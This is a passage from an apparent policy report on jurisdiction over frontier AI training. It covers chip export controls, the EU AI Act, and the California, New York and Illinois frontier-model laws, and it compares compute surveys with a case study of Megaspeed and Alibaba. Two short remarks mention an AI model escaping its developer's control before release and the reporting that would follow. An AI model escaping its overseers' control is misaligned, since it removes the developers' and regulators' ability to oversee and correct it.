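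Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), but BIS announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule. No operator ever had to report its worldwide computing power under the caps, so nobody knows whether BIS could have checked the figures. To do so, it would have needed a count of each operator's chips in every country, including those where it had no right of inspection. A safety regulator that wanted to limit or monitor training by location would need much the same count.

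### Host states and the chips on their territory

In July 2025, Malaysia adopted its own chip controls through a trade ministry directive that requires a permit for the export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Companies and individuals must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*. The ministry was also considering adding the chips to its permanent list of strategic items.

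The legal basis for Malaysia's directive on advanced AI chips is a "catch-all" clause in section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the ministry control unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) says the directive is meant to restrict chips that may be used in activities related to such weapons. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia Introduces New Export Control Directive for Advanced AI Chips* links the directive to concern that traders were using Malaysia as a hub to evade US export controls.

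The directive applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it. An operator that installs 50,000 chips in Johor and rents them to a frontier developer does not need a permit under the directive if the chips stay there. The directive shows that a host state may help to enforce another country's chip controls, but it gives Malaysia no information about training. Despite this cooperation, Malaysia is one of the five countries covered by the US licence requirement of November 2026.

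Probably no national government yet supervises frontier training solely because the computers are on its territory. The United States came close in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the training of the most capable models and on large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mention development within the state, but neither law requires a developer to seek approval for a training run or admit inspectors to a data centre.

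A host state would have a firm legal basis for such a rule but may have little reason to adopt one, because data centres bring investment and the developer can often rent chips elsewhere. The state would also need staff who could judge the safety of a model whose developer was thousands of kilometres away.

### The EU's market test

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act* reproduces, covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. Coverage does not depend on where the data centre is. A provider is a person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

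"Placing on the market" means making a model available in the Union for the first time, whether for payment or free of charge. Recital 97 gives examples such as access over a network and direct download. An American developer that trains a model in Norway and sells access to customers in Germany is therefore covered in the same way as a German developer that trains at home.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider can argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

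Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Recital 112 explains that developers allocate computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold. On this reading, the Commission could learn of a training run in another country while it was still in progress. The Commission would learn about the model and the amount of computation, but could not enter the data centre without the host state's consent.

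Under Article 54, providers based outside the Union must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years after the model's release, supplies information to the authorities on request and cooperates with them. It must end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to appoint a representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

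The representative solves part of the enforcement problem by giving officials someone to question inside the Union. But a law firm or small subsidiary acting as representative may know only what the developer sends it, and it cannot stop a training run abroad.

### Research and internal use under the AI Act

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6), in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excludes systems and models that exist only for scientific research. A developer that trained a model partly to make money would find this exemption hard to use. Article 2(8) is broader and excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service, although tests in real-world conditions remain covered. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* confirms that this second exemption applies to work on future products as well as pure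 science.

Article 2(8) is difficult to reconcile with early notification. If the Act does not apply to development before release, a developer could argue that it owes no notice until the model is on the market. The Commission could reply that Article 52 expressly refers to models that *will* meet the threshold, which would have little purpose if the duty began only at release. The Commission's reading seems stronger when the developer plans to sell in the Union, since the legislators clearly had planned training runs in mind. It is weak when the developer has no such plan, because the developer may never become a provider. The scope of the exemption also matters to the Commission's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

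Whether the Act covers a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally depends on where and how the company uses it. The definitions in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) distinguish models from systems, the finished applications that developers build around them. A company "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system for first use in the Union or uses it there itself. The term does not cover a model on its own.

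The Act does not apply if the developer uses the model only at its offices outside the Union and nobody uses the output in the Union. Such a developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, without having any obligations to the Commission.

If employees in Paris use an assistant built on the model, the developer has put a system into service in the Union. The Act's rules for systems then apply, but most of them concern prohibited practices and high-risk uses such as recruitment, so few might apply to an internal coding assistant. The duties that matter most for frontier safety, including evaluating models and reducing systemic risk, apply to model providers, and using a system internally does not clearly trigger them.

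Recital 97 leaves room for a broader reading. Under it, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties could apply to some other internal uses. If a developer used an unreleased model to run a service for European customers, the Commission could argue that the developer had in effect placed the model on the market. The Commission could also invoke Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union. Both arguments are plausible, but a recital cannot create a duty that the articles lack, only help to interpret them. The second argument also relies on the rules for systems rather than those for models.

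The gap matters because developers sometimes use unreleased models to write code or do AI research, and a model could escape control before its release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, with the stated aim of simplifying its implementation.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. Each covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This figure includes the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control with the developer), and none of the laws limits it to sales within the state.

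Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The American laws address internal use directly, whereas it is unclear whether the EU Act covers it. But they do not require developers to tell the state that a training run has begun. Developers publish the transparency report when they release a model, and they report on internal use only if they have assessed its risks.

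California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the widest wording. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer by what it trained and does not require it to have an office, a data centre or a customer in California. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not specifically address a developer's activity within the state. Taken literally, the law would cover Alibaba if it trained a large enough model in China and offered it only to Chinese customers.

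In practice, SB 53 works largely as a home-state law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so the state has a firm basis for regulating them wherever they train their models. But the law's definition of a developer does not depend on headquarters, so a company that moved its head office to Texas would still meet it. California would then have to rely on the company's sales or remaining staff in the state as the basis for regulating it.

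Section 1425 of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the purpose is mainly development or evaluation. It does not define "developed" or "operating".

The three verbs connect a model to New York in different ways. Deployment makes New York a market state, while development could make it a host state if the chips are there, or something like a home state if the engineers are. A model trained in Oregon by a team partly in Manhattan was arguably "developed" in part in New York, even if nobody in the state can buy it. Because the link is to the model rather than to a particular activity, a single deployment in New York also brings the developer's internal use of that model elsewhere within scope.

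The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires large developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, wherever they are headquartered. A developer that fails to register can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Developers must disclose their principal place of business and their offices in the state. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it. These disclosures give a regulator tracing a chain of subsidiaries better evidence than an exporter's guess about who controls a customer.

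Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes a power to disregard a company's legal structure when the company has organised itself in bad faith. The amended Act's provisions on scope and violations contain no such power. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a rich parent from avoiding the Act by training through a subsidiary with no income, but it does not make the parent responsible for every duty of the subsidiary.

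Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is harder to interpret. From January 2027, section 18 bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The sections on safety frameworks and incident reports do not repeat this territorial condition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats a link to Illinois as a condition of the whole Act. That reading is safer for the state because it avoids claiming jurisdiction over developers with no connection to Illinois.

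| Possible trigger | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | No effect | Disclosed on registration, but not a trigger | Disclosed on registration, but not a trigger |
| Development | Training above 10^26 operations anywhere | Same threshold, plus a link to New York | Same threshold, plus a link to Illinois for registration and probably for the rest |
| Deployment | Triggers a transparency report | Triggers a report and can supply the link | Triggers a report and can supply the link |
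| Revenue above $500 million | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. A market state could use such audits to examine a developer's safety practices without sending its own officials abroad. However, the audit covers the developer's compliance with its duties and does not require the auditor to visit a data centre or watch a training run.

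Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will offer their models across the country. This is plausible for publication duties, since a developer gains little from writing a separate framework for each state. But the argument assumes that developers release their models. A developer that used its best model only internally, and had no staff or computers in New York or Illinois, could fall outside both states' laws.

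The thresholds may change, because California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend updates. Its criteria, listed in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, include whether developers can tell before training that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify their status. SB 53 does not require data centre operators to help with this verification.

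### Constitutional limits on the states

US states face limits on their reach that a national government does not. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has not acted. This rule is known as the dormant Commerce Clause. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the RAISE Act's requirement of a link to New York could help protect it from a challenge under this rule, and notes that California has no equivalent.

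The most useful precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court considered a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all of the farms affected were in other states. The Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge and rejected their argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it controls business conduct elsewhere. A state may therefore set conditions on goods sold within it, even if producers must change what they do outside it.

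This decision supports New York's duties for models available to its residents, but it is weaker support for a law that applies without any sale in the state. The Court distinguished older cases in which a state had directly regulated transactions wholly outside its borders, and California would come close to doing that if it applied SB 53 to a model trained, used and sold only in Texas. Courts can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A developer would probably struggle to show this for a duty to publish safety documents, but might have a better case if 20 states required different audits.

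A Californian court could avoid the problem by reading SB 53 narrowly. State courts usually presume that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct outside California unless that intent is clear. But SB 53 requires courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. The most likely compromise is to require a meaningful link to California, such as a head office, engineers or customers there.

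Due process separately bars a court from hearing a case against a company that lacks sufficient contacts with the state. Courts can normally hear any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. Elsewhere, the claim must arise from what the company did in the state or directed at it. New York could therefore sue a foreign developer much more easily over a model the developer sold to New Yorkers than over one it never released.

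Federal policy can also override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. State laws applied to foreign developers may also interfere with national foreign policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. A state fine on a Chinese laboratory could face a similar challenge if the federal government had its own policy on that laboratory.

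### The five-country training run

The table applies these laws to the earlier example, in which a developer from country A uses a subsidiary in B to rent chips from an operator based in C. Suppose the data centre is in Malaysia (country D) and the users are in France (country E). A, B and C have no frontier AI laws. The run uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP on American chips, and the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue of $2 billion. The table treats New York's law as already in force.

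| Version of the example | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer sells the model in France | Model duties apply | Applies only on a literal reading | Does not apply |
| Developer also sells it in California and New York | Model duties apply | Applies | Applies |
| Developer uses it only in A | Does not apply | Applies only on a literal reading | Does not apply |
| Developer uses it only internally, including at an office in Paris | System rules apply, model duties uncertain | Applies only on a literal reading | Does not apply |
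| Developer uses it only in A, but trained it in New York State | Does not apply | Applies only on a literal reading | Applies |

The duties overlap most when the developer sells the model widely. If the model escaped its developer's control and injured someone, the developer would have to report to the Commission without undue delay, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Imminent danger to life would shorten the American deadlines to 24 hours. If the developer also sold the model in Illinois, it would have to file another report there within 72 hours. The reports would contain much the same facts, but the developer might have to describe the event under slightly different definitions.

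A smaller run using 5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below all three American thresholds, but the EU's presumption would still apply if the model were sold in France. Two US export licence requirements could also apply, neither of which involves a safety assessment. If the developer's ultimate parent were in China, renting this much compute would require a licence under section 744.24, whether or not anyone ever released the model. If the parent were in A, the rental would not need that licence, but an operator without an American parent would still need a licence to bring the chips to Malaysia.

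The clearest gap concerns a model that the developer trains in Malaysia and uses only in A. The Commission has no sale to regulate, New York has no link to the case, and California would have to defend a claim of jurisdiction over a company with no presence in the state. Malaysia could cut off the electricity, but its chip directive would not require the operator to report the training run. A could close this gap without the consent of the other four countries by passing a law that covers its own developers wherever they train, though it would still depend on the developer's records to know what had happened in Malaysia.

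## Surveys of where data centres stand and who operates them

In the five-country example, the developer's home state, the operator's home state and the host state all have a claim over the same training run. Few real countries could fill any of these roles for a frontier model. Several research groups have surveyed which countries host AI computing power and whose companies run it. They count different things, and their results disagree about which governments could supervise frontier training.

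### 775 projects outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues, the source of the earlier 48% figure for American operators, looked for data centre projects in 193 countries and found 775, spread across 123 of those countries. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and trade databases. They took no facts from the AI-generated summaries and reviewed every entry by hand.

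Searching by country finds projects in small states that a search based on a list of big cloud companies would miss. But the wording of the question probably favoured projects with government backing or a well-known foreign partner over private data centres that nobody had called sovereign.

A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment, which totalled $360 billion, as a proxy for computing power. This assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, although wages, import costs and bulk discounts vary. A billion dollars spent on storing company records also buys far less training capacity than a billion spent on AI chips. Planned projects count as much as finished ones, even though 12% of all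 projects, and 30% of those in Malaysia, had reported setbacks such as delays or cancellations.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

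American companies ran fewer than one in five projects but accounted for nearly half of the recorded investment. Among American and Chinese operators, only American companies were present in 26 countries and only Chinese companies in eight. Both were present in five countries: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia.

### Gaps in the operator figures

The largest gap is the 36% of value with no identified operator, which may be partly because some planned projects had not yet announced one. The American share would be 48% if none of these operators were American and 84% if all of them were. For AI projects, the range is 56% to 81%. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75% of the value.

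Missing investment figures may matter as much as missing names. Foreign operators from outside the United States and China accounted for 12% of the projects (about 93) but almost none of the recorded investment. These operators include large European firms such as Orange and OVH, so many of their projects probably had no published investment figure.

The study also undercounts Chinese facilities, because some governments deliberately underreport their computing projects. An extra $100 billion of Chinese projects, for example, would cut the American share from 48% to about 38%. The paper estimates that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value, but that figure appears to add the American share to the whole Chinese share, including Chinese companies' projects in China. Their projects outside China make up only 1% of the total, and counting only those lowers the foreign share to about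 49%.

The data stop in the third quarter of 2024. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world had roughly 13 times as much AI computing power in late 2026 as when the researchers finished collecting data. Their list of planned projects covers some of this growth, but it could not include projects announced later.

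### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, researchers at Oxford and two other universities, counted places instead of money. They used the websites and customer interfaces of six large American and Chinese cloud providers to list their cloud regions as of October 2023. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where a provider's customers can run their work. The researchers found 187 regions in 39 countries and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. Of these regions, 101 offered at least one of the chip types on the researchers' list.

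They then sorted countries by their best chip. The "Compute North" consists of the United States, China and 15 others that offered the A100 or the H100, the chips most useful for training. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models. All other countries are in the "Compute Desert". The researchers suggest that a Compute North government could require an audit of a developer's algorithms and data before training starts on its territory.

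Membership of the Compute North indicates that a country has the right kind of chip, but not how many it has. Providers treat the quantities as highly confidential, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed would or could give figures. Under the assumptions used earlier for the H100, a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 103,000 A100s. The census counts a region with a few hundred A100s the same as one with enough for the whole run.

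The census also leaves out private and government-owned machines and Google's own AI chips. Finland therefore falls in the Compute Desert, although its LUMI supercomputer, a joint European project, has 11,912 AI chips made by AMD.

The experts explain the pattern partly by how close chips need to be to users. A voice assistant works badly if its server is far away, so providers spread chips for running models around the world. Developers can send training work to distant regions with little loss of performance, so providers can concentrate their best chips in a few places. This flexibility matters for oversight because a developer that dislikes one host state's rules can train in another if enough chips are available there.

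The OECD has since used the same method to build an official indicator, described in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*.

### Territory, provider and chip supplier

Lehdonvirta and colleagues acknowledged that they had ignored the cloud providers' nationality. A follow-up by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), applies the three levels described earlier (territory, provider and chip supplier) and adds three European providers to the original six.

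ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the follow-up found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, and that 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. The United States hosted 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. The Decoder reports that American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

Together, the two counts show that the host state and the operator's home state often differ. At most 26 of the 87 American-run regions can be in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 of the 106 regions outside the country, or 58%. At least 21 of the 27 regions in the EU had a non-European provider. The 58% is close to the 56% that Richardson and colleagues found for AI projects by value, but this may be partly coincidence, since the follow-up covers only nine large providers and leaves out local ones.

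At the third level, most of the chips came from Nvidia. Richardson and colleagues likewise found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip data. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had data centres on their territory run by their own companies.

### Supercomputers and the largest AI data centres

A third kind of survey measures the machines themselves. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and estimated the performance of each. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%. Companies' share had grown rapidly, while the share held by governments and universities had fallen. The largest machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost $7 billion.

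These figures are a better guide to frontier training than a count of cloud regions, because they reflect size. But Epoch AI, the research organisation that hosts the dataset, estimates that it covered only 10–20% of global performance, and has since retired it in favour of newer data. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound.

Epoch AI now estimates national shares from customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18% or so, but they host 64% of the cloud regions in the Oxford follow-up.

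Customs records can also be wrong, because smugglers hide where chips are going. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

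Epoch also tracks individual sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch's list contained more than 60 very large data centres, either operating or under construction. Together they had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27% of the world's AI computing power. By 18 November the list had grown to 96 sites, 76 of them in operation, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. An average site on the July list had the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s, six times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. A regulator that knew only these sites would know most of the sites that could easily host such a run, but would miss smaller ones that could still complete it.

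Ownership is more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five companies headquartered in the United States (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on large cloud companies. For example, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI will use at a site under construction in New Mexico.

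Epoch also finds that most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier developers. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore only a rough guide to its share of frontier training.

### China under each way of counting

China's position depends heavily on the method.

| What the survey counts | China's position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions with AI chips in China, October 2023 | 27 of 101, the most of any country | Lehdonvirta and colleagues |
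| Cloud regions with AI chips in China, follow-up | 22 of 132 | ITPro |
| Cloud regions with AI chips run by Chinese companies, anywhere | 39 of 132 | The Decoder |
| Value of projects outside the United States run by Chinese companies, 2024 | 5% | Richardson and colleagues |
| Performance of AI supercomputers in China, 2025 | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI computing power that ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Epoch AI |
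| Largest AI data centres, July 2026 | 3 of more than 60 | Liang |

China led the October 2023 count of places and came close behind the United States in the follow-up, but it is far behind in estimates of computing power. Most of its regions in 2023 offered only V100s, and none offered the H100. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimates of computing power are the better guide for questions about frontier training, though secrecy and smuggling probably make some of them too low.

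### How many states could oversee frontier training

*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* groups the models in an Epoch database by the country of the organisation that built them. The United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training computation for frontier models. If jurisdiction followed the developer's headquarters, any other country's rules would currently cover very little of that computation.

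Basing jurisdiction on data centres rather than headquarters gives more governments a role. The Oxford follow-up found cloud chips suitable for training in 24 countries, and other countries could have them in private data centres. But the United States and China together hold about 82% of the computing power, so the other host countries could supervise only a small part of what developers do today.

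That small share is still a lot of chips. If 12 million H100s are 27% of the world's total, then 18% is very roughly 8 million, or about 250 times what one 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. These chips are scattered over many countries and mostly busy with other work, but a developer that wanted to leave the United States would still have places to move to.

Operators extend American reach further than territory alone. Richardson and colleagues estimate the share of world computing power over which the United States has some claim by adding the part on its soil to the part its companies run elsewhere:

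0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The first number comes from the market research firm Synergy and covers the data centres of the largest cloud and internet companies, which do much besides AI. Epoch's figures give about 82%, assuming that American companies run none of China's 10% and 56% of the other 18%. No other state comes close, and the United States has both the territorial claim and the claim through the operator for most of the world's AI chips.

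The Netherlands is an example of a smaller host. In 2023 it was the only country besides the United States with a cloud region that offered the H100, but none of the nine providers in the follow-up is Dutch, so it had no operator of its own to instruct. Its strongest influence over frontier chips may come from ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

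None of these surveys measures the market anchor, which is open to any country where people buy a model.

### A claim over the operator and control of the data centre

The figure of 76% or 82% measures where the United States has a legal argument, but how useful that argument is depends on what the operator can do. If the US government ordered an American cloud company to stop a customer's training run in Norway, the company's staff could probably suspend the customer's account from the United States. A company that only rents out space, electricity and cooling to customers who bring their own servers may not know what they are running, and would need someone in Norway to cut the power. Richardson and colleagues' list of American operators includes Equinix, whose main business is this kind of rental.

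The host state can also intervene. Norway could forbid the shutdown, and it could act immediately against the company's employees and expensive equipment there. US and Chinese laws compel cloud companies to hand over data held abroad, but an order to copy a file does not require anyone to shut down a machine in another country.

Host states do not automatically have control either. On 1 December 2026, a Malaysian minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities were struggling to enforce new chip rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names. Malaysia had an undisputed territorial claim over the data centres but did not know whose chips were in them. Norway has dealt with part of this problem by requiring data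 centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

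## Case reports of subsidiaries, rented chips and a relocated headquarters

A survey can record an operator's nationality only if somebody knows who is behind the company, and registers, inquiries and press reports suggest that this can be hard to find out. Megaspeed, which buys Nvidia chips and rents them out, grew out of a Chinese gaming company and is now formally Singaporean. Alibaba and ByteDance remained openly Chinese and rented chips from foreign operators. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore, but China still ordered it to undo its sale to Meta.

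### Megaspeed's origins in a gaming company

Megaspeed began in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based on business filings. The old name came from 7Road, a Chinese company that Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes as a gaming business with ties to the state. US Senator Tom Cotton (2025), who asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, called 7Road a government-owned cloud company. Both accounts describe Megaspeed as a spin-off.

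Since the spin-off, Megaspeed's sole shareholder has been Swiftdata, a Singaporean company incorporated in October 2023. The only officers listed for either company are the same two Singapore citizens, a director and a company secretary. BIS released its headquarters rule for advanced chips in October 2023 too, which suggests a link, but the restructuring had probably begun before the rule because Megaspeed had changed its name seven months earlier.

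Swiftdata, which owns Megaspeed, moved its registered address in April 2026. Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, found another business at the new address. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, because small companies often register at an address where they do no work. But it makes the register of little help in finding out where Megaspeed is managed.

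Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. According to Cotton's letter, which relies on a New York Times investigation, Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales in 2024. Those sales were about $115 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Two per cent of that is $2.3 billion, which fits the growth in Megaspeed's assets.

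If an H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the server, $2.3 billion would buy about 58,000 H100s. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,500. Megaspeed was therefore buying chips on the scale of frontier training, although they may have been of several types and at several sites.

Its accounts also show that it spent only $844,555 on investing activities in 2024, which cannot explain an increase of nearly $3 billion in assets. Most of the money presumably came from suppliers' credit, customers' advance payments or loans.

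### The Malaysian subsidiary and its agreement with Alibaba

Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets in 2024. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and chips and installs them in data centres where it rents space. The building, the chips and the computing work can therefore each belong to a different company.

*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) uses corporate records to connect Speedmatrix with Alibaba. In June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim these assets if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

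The purpose of the arrangement is less certain. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's shares, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) refers to billion-dollar advance payments connected with computing rentals. Both a lender and a customer that had paid years of rent in advance would want a pledge over the equipment, but neither would normally get the right to run Speedmatrix from day to day.

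If Alibaba was mainly a customer, the arrangement was probably lawful in 2024 as an ordinary rental. But if Alibaba in practice owned the chips and Speedmatrix held them for it, suppliers arguably needed a licence under the headquarters rule, even though the same servers could have done the same work in either case.

### Inquiries in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement the Department of Justice (2026) published on 17 November. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed together and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

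On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule that added seven companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item subject to the US export rules, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will presume that it should refuse applications. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. BIS did not claim to have proved that any chip reached an unauthorised user.

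*Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026) reports that Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and denied any diversion. The listing may have changed little for advanced chips, since the headquarters rule already covered Apex as a subsidiary of a Chinese company. The listing also extends the restrictions to ordinary American goods and software.

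Nvidia has said that it looked into the claims of diversion and "debunked" them, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports Bloomberg's finding that more of Nvidia's chips reached Megaspeed after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The two claims can both be true. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, so a customer that Nvidia refuses may still find a seller.

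Megaspeed also denies any illegal transfer. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Nvidia and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no evidence of violations. The ministry rejected that account of its role. Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* that the ministry's visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared either Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. In November 2026 Megaspeed hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

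A census could show whether the chips are still in the data centres, but not who had used them, which a safety regulator would need to know. The Malaysian ministry's visits had the same problem, since counting servers reveals little about what they are used for. Malaysia also requires no permit to import AI chips, which helps to explain why it had to ask the United States who the importers were.

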